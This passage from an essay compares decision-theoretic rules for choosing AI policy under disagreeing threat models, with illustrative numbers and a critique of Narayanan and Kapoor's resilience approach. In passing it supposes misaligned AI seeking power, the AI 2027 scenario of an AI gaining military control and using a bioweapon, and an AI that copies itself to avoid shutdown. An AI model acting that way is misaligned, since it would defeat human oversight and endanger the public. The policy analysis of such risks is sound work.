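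Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend more permissive rules, under which refusing both bets can be reasonable. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not established his case against imprecise credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even if every decision rule for imprecise credences were bad, that wouldn't show that the credences themselves were irrational.

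The permissive reply is less convincing for governments than for individual gamblers. A government makes many related decisions, and if it can justify each one by a different point in its range, nobody can hold it to a consistent policy. But Elga's argument is about perfectly rational agents. He says that some of the rules he discusses could be advice for people who fall short of that ideal, and that his argument would not count against those rules if they were used that way. No government can state its credence in takeover to the nearest percentage point, so it can use a range to check its conclusions whichever side is right about perfectly rational agents.

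Ranges make experts harder to assess. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a proof that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities, meaning that no rule rewards honest ranges the way the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. A government that wanted to weight its advisers by their track records would therefore still have to ask each for a single probability.

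## Choosing a policy when the models disagree

After the quiet years, the hypothetical government's credence in takeover lies between 1.9% and 4.5% if it allows for a 10% contamination of its prior. It still has to choose one policy. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for doing so, and each of the three policies in the running example is best under at least one rule.

The rules differ in how they treat different kinds of uncertainty. *Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026) uses *risk* for uncertainty within one model, such as the 40% chance of catastrophe under Spread if the takeover model is true. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which of the listed models is right, and *misspecification* is, as before, the possibility that none of them is right.

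### Expected loss and worst cases

A government that minimizes expected loss treats risk and ambiguity alike. After the quiet years it chooses Spread, with an expected risk of 4.1%. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) cites Leonard Savage's classic 1954 argument for this rule. Savage showed that anyone whose choices satisfy a set of reasonable axioms must choose as if they had a credence in every possibility and minimized their expected loss.

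People who prefer known odds, as in Ellsberg's urn, violate those axioms. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened one of them, which says that someone who prefers one option to another still does after each is mixed with the same third option. They required this only when the third option's outcome is guaranteed. They also assumed *uncertainty aversion*, meaning that someone indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. A person who satisfies these and some standard conditions acts as if she had a set of priors and judged each option by the prior that gives it the lowest expected utility. This rule is called *maxmin expected utility*.

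Over the 10% contamination set, the worst case is 6.7% for Restrict, 4.95% for Mix and 4.98% for Spread, so the government would choose Mix. But these worst cases occur under different priors. Spread has its worst case when the contamination is all on takeover, and Mix when it is all on erosion. Under the first prior, Mix is better than Spread by less than 0.04 percentage points. Under the second, Spread is better by 0.40 points, so by choosing Mix the government would give up about eleven times as much in the second case as it would gain in the first. The choice is also sensitive to the contamination level, since Spread has the lower worst case whenever that level is below about 9.3%.

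An older rule, which Abraham Wald developed around 1950, uses no credences. The government finds the highest risk that any model gives each policy, which is 12% for Restrict, 25% for Mix and 40% for Spread, and chooses Restrict, the policy for which this is lowest. The quiet years don't affect the choice, because they changed only the credences.

Wald's rule doesn't use credences, so whoever writes the list of models can decide the policy. Suppose somebody adds a model in which aliens are watching the Earth and will destroy it if a few actors control its AI. In this model, catastrophe is certain under Restrict, has a 50% chance under Mix and never happens under Spread. The highest chances of catastrophe in any model are now 100% for Restrict, 50% for Mix and 40% for Spread, so the government switches to Spread. If it had minimized expected loss and given the alien model a credence of one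 in a billion, its choice would not have changed. Under Wald's rule, a remote possibility can determine the choice just by being on the list, without the enormous stakes that fanaticism requires.

### Regret

*Regret* is the difference between a policy's loss and the loss of the best policy under the same model. A government that follows *minimax regret* chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If the takeover model is true, Restrict is the best policy, and the regret is 15 percentage points for Mix and 30 for Spread. Restrict's largest regret is 4 points, under the erosion model, so Restrict is also the minimax regret choice.

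This rule improves on Wald's by ignoring harm that no policy could prevent. If someone added a model in which the risk was 90% whatever the government did, every policy would have the same worst case, and Wald's rule could no longer choose between them. The regrets would not change. But the alien model would still change the choice to Spread, because this rule doesn't use credences either.

The government can also calculate regret over the contamination set instead of the bare list. The largest regret is then 2.2 points for Restrict, 0.40 for Mix and 0.04 for Spread. So the worst-case rule selects Mix and the regret rule selects Spread, even though both use the same set of priors. Regret seems the better guide here because it compares the policies under one prior at a time.

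Regret also has a defect, because adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. Suppose licensing leaves a risk of 10% under takeover and 18% under erosion, while auditing leaves 20% and 10%. The largest regrets are 8 points for licensing and 10 for auditing, so the government chooses licensing. Then a lobbyist proposes a third measure, which leaves 30% under takeover but only 2% under erosion. Its largest regret is 20 points, so the government rejects it. But it raises licensing's largest regret to 16 while auditing's stays at 10, so the government switches to auditing. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* finds that such reversals are very widespread under minimax regret. It also reports that the economist Jörg Stoye found eight axioms that imply the rule, so axioms alone don't settle which rule to use.

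A planner who can split or randomize a choice can reduce the largest regret further. According to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), a planner using minimax regret would always do so when there are two options and it is unclear which is better. If the government had only Restrict and Spread to choose from, it would choose Restrict with a probability of 88%, which would lower the largest regret from 4 points to 3.5. A health service can split the choice by giving different treatments to different patients. But a government can't restrict AI in only 88% of its territory, because people can copy a model released anywhere. It would have to draw lots, which few voters would accept.

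### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the credences but let a person dislike ambiguity. She calculates the expected loss under each model, applies a function that makes large expected losses count more than proportionally, and averages the results, weighted by her credences. The credences express what she believes, and the function's shape expresses how much she dislikes ambiguity. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes this approach as the closest in spirit to ordinary Bayesian decision-making among the alternatives it reviews.

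Suppose the government squares each model's risk before averaging, so that a 40% risk counts 16 times as much as a 10% risk. Taking the square root of the average turns it back into a percentage. Mix is now clearly the best policy, at 6.4%, compared with 7.4% for Restrict and 7.5% for Spread.

With another function, exp(*a* × risk), the government can vary its aversion *a*. Spread is best if *a* is below 2.5, Mix from there to about 16, and Restrict above that. At 2.5, a model with a 40% risk counts 2.7 times as much as an equally credible model with no risk. At 16, it counts about 600 times as much. The rule becomes expected loss as *a* approaches zero, and Wald's worst case as *a* grows without limit.

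It is hard to see why a government should have this taste when the loss is a catastrophe. A 2% credence in a model in which the risk is 40% adds the same 0.8% chance of catastrophe as an undisputed 0.8% risk, and disagreement among experts would not make the victims worse off. A better reason to use the curved function, given by Ghirri and colleagues, is that it allows for doubt about the credences themselves. It then serves much the same purpose as the contamination set, but the value of *a* is even harder to judge than the amount of contamination.

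### Rules that allow every model to be wrong

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a decision rule for people who think all their models are approximations. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) give axioms for it. They call models with a substantive rationale "structured", which would include the government's three threat models, and call all other probability distributions "unstructured". The decision-maker considers both kinds, but gives an unstructured distribution less influence the further it is from the nearest structured model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

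For a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, the calculation is short. If a model puts the risk at *q*, the risk adjusted for misspecification is

log(1 − *q* + *q* × exp(*f*)) ÷ *f*

where *f* measures how much the decision-maker fears misspecification. With *f* at 1, a risk of 1% becomes 1.7% and a risk of 40% becomes 52%.

In the original version, the decision-maker then judges each policy by its worst structured model. The results are 19% for Restrict, 36% for Mix and 52% for Spread, so Restrict is best. It would be best for any value of *f*, because the adjustment never reverses the order of two risks. As *f* approaches zero, the rule becomes Wald's.

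Ghirri and colleagues also give a Bayesian version, which averages the adjusted risks, weighting each model by its credence, the probability that it is the best approximation on the list. With no further doubts about the credences, the adjusted risks average 9.7% for Restrict, 7.1% for Mix and 6.4% for Spread. The adjustment doubles Spread's lead over Mix because it raises small risks by a larger factor than big ones, so the takeover model's 40% matters relatively less.

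In climate policy, Ghirri and colleagues found that fear of misspecification leads to stricter limits on total emissions and less reliance on temporarily exceeding a target. That result doesn't carry over to AI, because cutting emissions further is cautious under most climate models, while each of the government's AI policies is cautious under one threat model and risky under another.

The table collects the results after the quiet years. All the numbers are illustrative.

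| Rule | Credences used | Restrict | Mix | Spread | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | One set | 6.1% | 4.5% | 4.1% | Spread |
| Misspecification, averaged | One set | 9.7% | 7.1% | 6.4% | Spread |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, squared | One set | 7.4% | 6.4% | 7.5% | Mix |
| Maxmin expected utility | 10% contamination | 6.7% | 4.95% | 4.98% | Mix |
| Minimax regret, in points | 10% contamination | 2.2 | 0.40 | 0.04 | Spread |
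| Worst model | None | 12% | 25% | 40% | Restrict |
| Minimax regret, in points | None | 4 | 15 | 30 | Restrict |
| Misspecification, worst model | None | 19% | 36% | 52% | Restrict |

Every rule without credences leads to Restrict, and every rule with them leads to Spread or Mix. Whether to use credences therefore matters more here than which credence-based rule to use.

### The case against using probabilities in policy

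Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base AI policy on probabilities of catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past events, by deriving the figure from a trusted theory, or by pointing to a good record of personal judgement. Astronomers can combine the first two for asteroids. AI has no similar past events and no such theory, so forecasters must rely on judgement, and their estimates differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it below 0.12%.

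Track records don't help much either. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One reports it exactly, and the other does the same but never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. Someone could exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone being able to tell. This is a good argument against trusting high estimates because of who made them, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high.

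Their other argument is about legitimacy. They say a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a ban on releasing open models would do this if it were based on a guess about the risk.

In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they add that compromise is unlikely to work because the remedies conflict. The example shows when they are right. Mix is halfway between Restrict and Spread on takeover risk but slightly better than halfway on the other two models, at 9% where halfway would be 10%, and 1.5% where halfway would be 2%. If it were only halfway on those too, its expected loss would be the average of the other two policies' losses, and it could never be better than both. A compromise is worth choosing only if it keeps more of the benefits than an average of the two policies would. One that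 leaked enough AI to permit a takeover and still created a monopoly would be worse than either extreme.

They would replace cost-benefit analysis with policies that people of differing values can accept and that help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. They call the overall approach *resilience*, meaning the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. They describe three groups of policies as "no regret":

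- protecting democratic foundations such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, for example through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government
- direct protections such as early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who adopt AI

A fourth group of policies, which includes open model releases and more competition, helps if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The recommendation is to pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

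They developed the argument in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson's claim that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government powers. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that nuclear non-proliferation was at least enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no such bottleneck, and openly available models catch up with the best closed ones within months. If restrictions delay the spread of AI capabilities only by months, governments should use that time to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids and to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

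They admit that restricting access might help in the short run, and that governments have neglected resilience. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. But their essay is mostly about people misusing AI, and better patching or DNA screening would only partly protect against an AI system that itself seeks power.

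### What remains if the probabilities go

A government that takes this advice still has to choose a policy. The standard rules for choosing without credences all favour Restrict when applied to the table, and Restrict is close to the policy Narayanan and Kapoor reject. To avoid that result, they have to treat takeover as less likely than the other models, which means giving it a credence, at least implicitly. Jackson and colleagues write that work on catastrophic AI risk has produced detailed scenarios but few ways to give them probabilities, so officials find it hard to use the scenarios to set thresholds or compare policies.

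Their argument about enforcement is stronger, because it concerns the risks in the table instead of the credences. If Restrict fails half the time and then leaves the same 40% takeover risk as Spread, its average risk under the takeover model is 25%. That is the same as Mix's, and Mix is better under the other two models. Restrict would then not be the uniquely best policy at any credence, even for a government certain that the takeover model is right. People who favour restriction therefore need to show that it can be enforced.

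### Whether "speculative" risks deserve less weight

Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning one whose true level may be zero. The AI Futures Project calls this category incoherent because someone with perfect foresight would put the probability of nuclear war, like that of AI catastrophe, at either 0% or 100%, and everyone else has to work with incomplete knowledge. The group accepts that AI is the harder case, but thinks the difference is one of degree.

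It also argues that setting such risks aside repeats a mistake from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought. The "growthers" saw how fast the virus was spreading in Wuhan and extrapolated. The "base-raters" answered that most of the world doesn't change quickly most of the time, and that a global disaster required assumptions nobody had yet proved. The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor reason like the base-raters and that their position amounts to treating a danger as absent because it is very uncertain.

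One pandemic proves little, and the group itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, when the worriers were wrong. It also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly recommend ignoring speculative risks, and their 2025 essay makes reducing uncertainty a major policy goal. The charge fits their earlier essay better, because there they told governments to reject policies that would seem compelling only if the risk were urgent, and to prefer ones that help "even if the risk is negligible". A commenter asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

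That reader was right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, the asteroid YR4, supports the same conclusion. The true chance of an impact was either zero or 100%. That was a reason to keep measuring, but not to treat the astronomers' 2% estimate as zero. When a decision can't wait, a speculative estimate of 2% should get the same weight as any other estimate of 2%.

In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, Manski drew a different lesson from the pandemic, that researchers should measure uncertainty credibly and report it openly. Everyone acknowledged that the disease, its spread and people's reactions were uncertain, but few had measured how uncertain they were. For AI, this would mean publishing a range of credences with the reasons for it, which would answer much of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about falsely precise numbers without giving up numbers.

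### Which policies are robust

A policy is robust in the strict sense if it lowers the risk under every model. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues use a comparison of this kind, in which one option is safely better than another only if every structured model ranks it at least as high. By that standard, none of the government's three policies is safely better than another, but adding some smaller measures might safely improve any of them.

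Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and expertise in government are good candidates for robust policies. Under the takeover model they make hidden problems more likely to be discovered, and under the other models they expose accidents and abuses of power. Screening DNA orders also seems robust, because it protects against human terrorists and removes one of the easier routes for a hostile AI like the one in *AI 2027*, which used a biological weapon. Support for the free press does little against a sudden takeover, but it helps under the other two models and has no obvious way to backfire.

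Helping defenders to adopt AI is a robust policy only if they can verify what their AI is doing. Narayanan and Kapoor list it among the policies that help whatever happens, and they are right if the AI is trustworthy. If the takeover model is true, the policy would install misaligned systems in hospitals, power grids and government offices, which is roughly how the AI in *AI 2027* came to control the military. Under the erosion model, it moves more work and judgement from people to machines. Governments should therefore pay for verification along with the AI.

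By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, open releases fail the test. Their advice to pursue such releases cautiously and stay ready to change course is also hard to follow, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Even robust measures may be too weak. If reporting rules cut every risk in the table by a tenth, Spread would still carry a 36% risk under the takeover model. Every expected loss would also fall by a tenth, so the government would still face the same choice among Restrict, Mix and Spread.

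### Looking for the conditions under which a policy fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed *robust decision making* for problems where people can't agree on a model. Analysts start with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. They use a computer to test it under thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions under which it misses its goal. They then revise the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again. They need to discuss probabilities only at the end, when they ask whether the remaining conditions for failure are likely enough to matter.

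Suppose the government wants to keep the overall risk below 7%, and erosion and normal technology share the rest of the credence as before. Spread meets the goal if the credence in takeover is below 10%, Mix if it is below 14.3%, and Restrict if it is below 25%, so Restrict is the most robust policy. If the goal is 5%, Restrict never meets it, Spread does at credences below 4.5%, and Mix does below 4.8%, so Mix is the most robust. The most robust policy therefore depends on the goal, and a government can choose its goal to suit the policy it already prefers.

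The method is most useful for writing down in advance what would change the policy. A government could adopt Mix and announce that it would move to Restrict if an independent evaluator found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. It could also announce equally specific conditions for moving to Spread. People who hold different threat models could agree on such a plan even if they expected different conditions to be met.

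### Information and reversible steps

The *value of information* is the amount by which learning something would lower the expected loss. Before the quiet years, learning which model was true would have lowered the expected risk by 2.1 percentage points. Afterwards, it would lower it by 0.65 points, because the government gives only 2.2% credence to the one model that would change its choice.

A realistic test is worth less than perfect knowledge. Suppose a test raises an alarm 80% of the time if the takeover model is true and 5% of the time if it is not. An alarm would raise the credence in takeover to 26%, and the government would choose Restrict. Without an alarm, it would keep Spread. The test would lower expected risk from 4.1% to 3.7%, about 60% of the reduction that perfect knowledge would achieve. Information that can't change the policy has no value for this decision. After the quiet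 years, that includes any result less than twice as probable under takeover as under each of the other models, unless it might change the policy when combined with further evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging every AI policy partly by the evidence it would produce. For example, open models let outside researchers study risks, while closed ones make it easier to monitor how people use them. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend collaborations between researchers with opposing views. An eight-week collaboration in 2023 changed few minds, so experiments on AI systems may be more useful than further debate.

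Information helps only if the government can still act on it. Suppose nobody can undo Spread, but the government can turn Mix into either of the other policies later. Suppose also that a tenth of the total risk falls in a trial period, after which the government might learn which model is true. If it is sure to learn this, starting with Mix gives a risk of 3.6%, compared with 4.1% for starting with Spread. Starting with Mix is better if the chance of learning is above about 6%. Starting with Restrict is better than starting with Spread only if that chance is above one third.

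This is a stronger argument for Mix than the worst-case rule provided, because that rule depended on a difference of 0.03 points. But it requires Mix to be reversible in both directions. Reversal could fail if copies of a model leaked during the trial period, or if those who gained power under a restrictive regime refused to give it up. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that extraordinary powers would keep growing, but courts and later administrations eventually reversed one of their historical examples, the American restrictions on encryption software.

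### A committee that disagrees about its models

Central banks regularly make decisions like this. Members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee disagree about how the economy works but still set a rate at every meeting. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, explain that members may disagree about what has happened to the economy, how the effects spread, or which outcomes are worst. A single forecast from each member doesn't separate these sources of disagreement. Separating them would also help with AI. Two officials might both favour Restrict, one because takeover seems likely and the other because it seems unlikely but far worse than any other outcome.

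Adrian and colleagues propose weighting scenarios so that their mixture comes as close as possible to a separate overall forecast. They tested this on the staff briefing of December 2007, just before the financial crisis. The staff expected the economy to grow by 1.3% in 2008. In their worst domestic scenario, a credit crunch, it shrank by 0.4%. The New York Fed, which dealt with the large banks daily, put the chance that the economy would shrink at 25%, while a survey of professional forecasters implied 7%. Matching the New York Fed's forecast gives the credit crunch a weight of 24%, and matching the survey gives it 1%.

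No set of weights reproduced either forecast well. The staff had built all their scenarios with one economic model, which left out the bank runs and forced sales that make a crisis worse. The actual downturn was more severe than their worst case. Adrian and colleagues suggest that staff design new scenarios for the outcomes they have missed, or add a deliberately vague "backstop" scenario that covers a wider range than the others. For threat models, a backstop would give the catch-all a definite forecast without providing a reason to believe that forecast.

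They stress that their weights are not generally probabilities and that the method doesn't choose a policy. They also warn against averaging the policies that would suit each scenario. A government that is 2.2% sure of takeover, for example, should not impose 2.2% of the Restrict policy, because a policy changes what happens next and what people learn from it.

The comparison with AI also has a limit. The committee normally meets eight times a year, so it can correct a wrong interest rate within weeks, although some damage may already have been done. A government that has allowed the release of a dangerous model has no similar chance to correct its decision.
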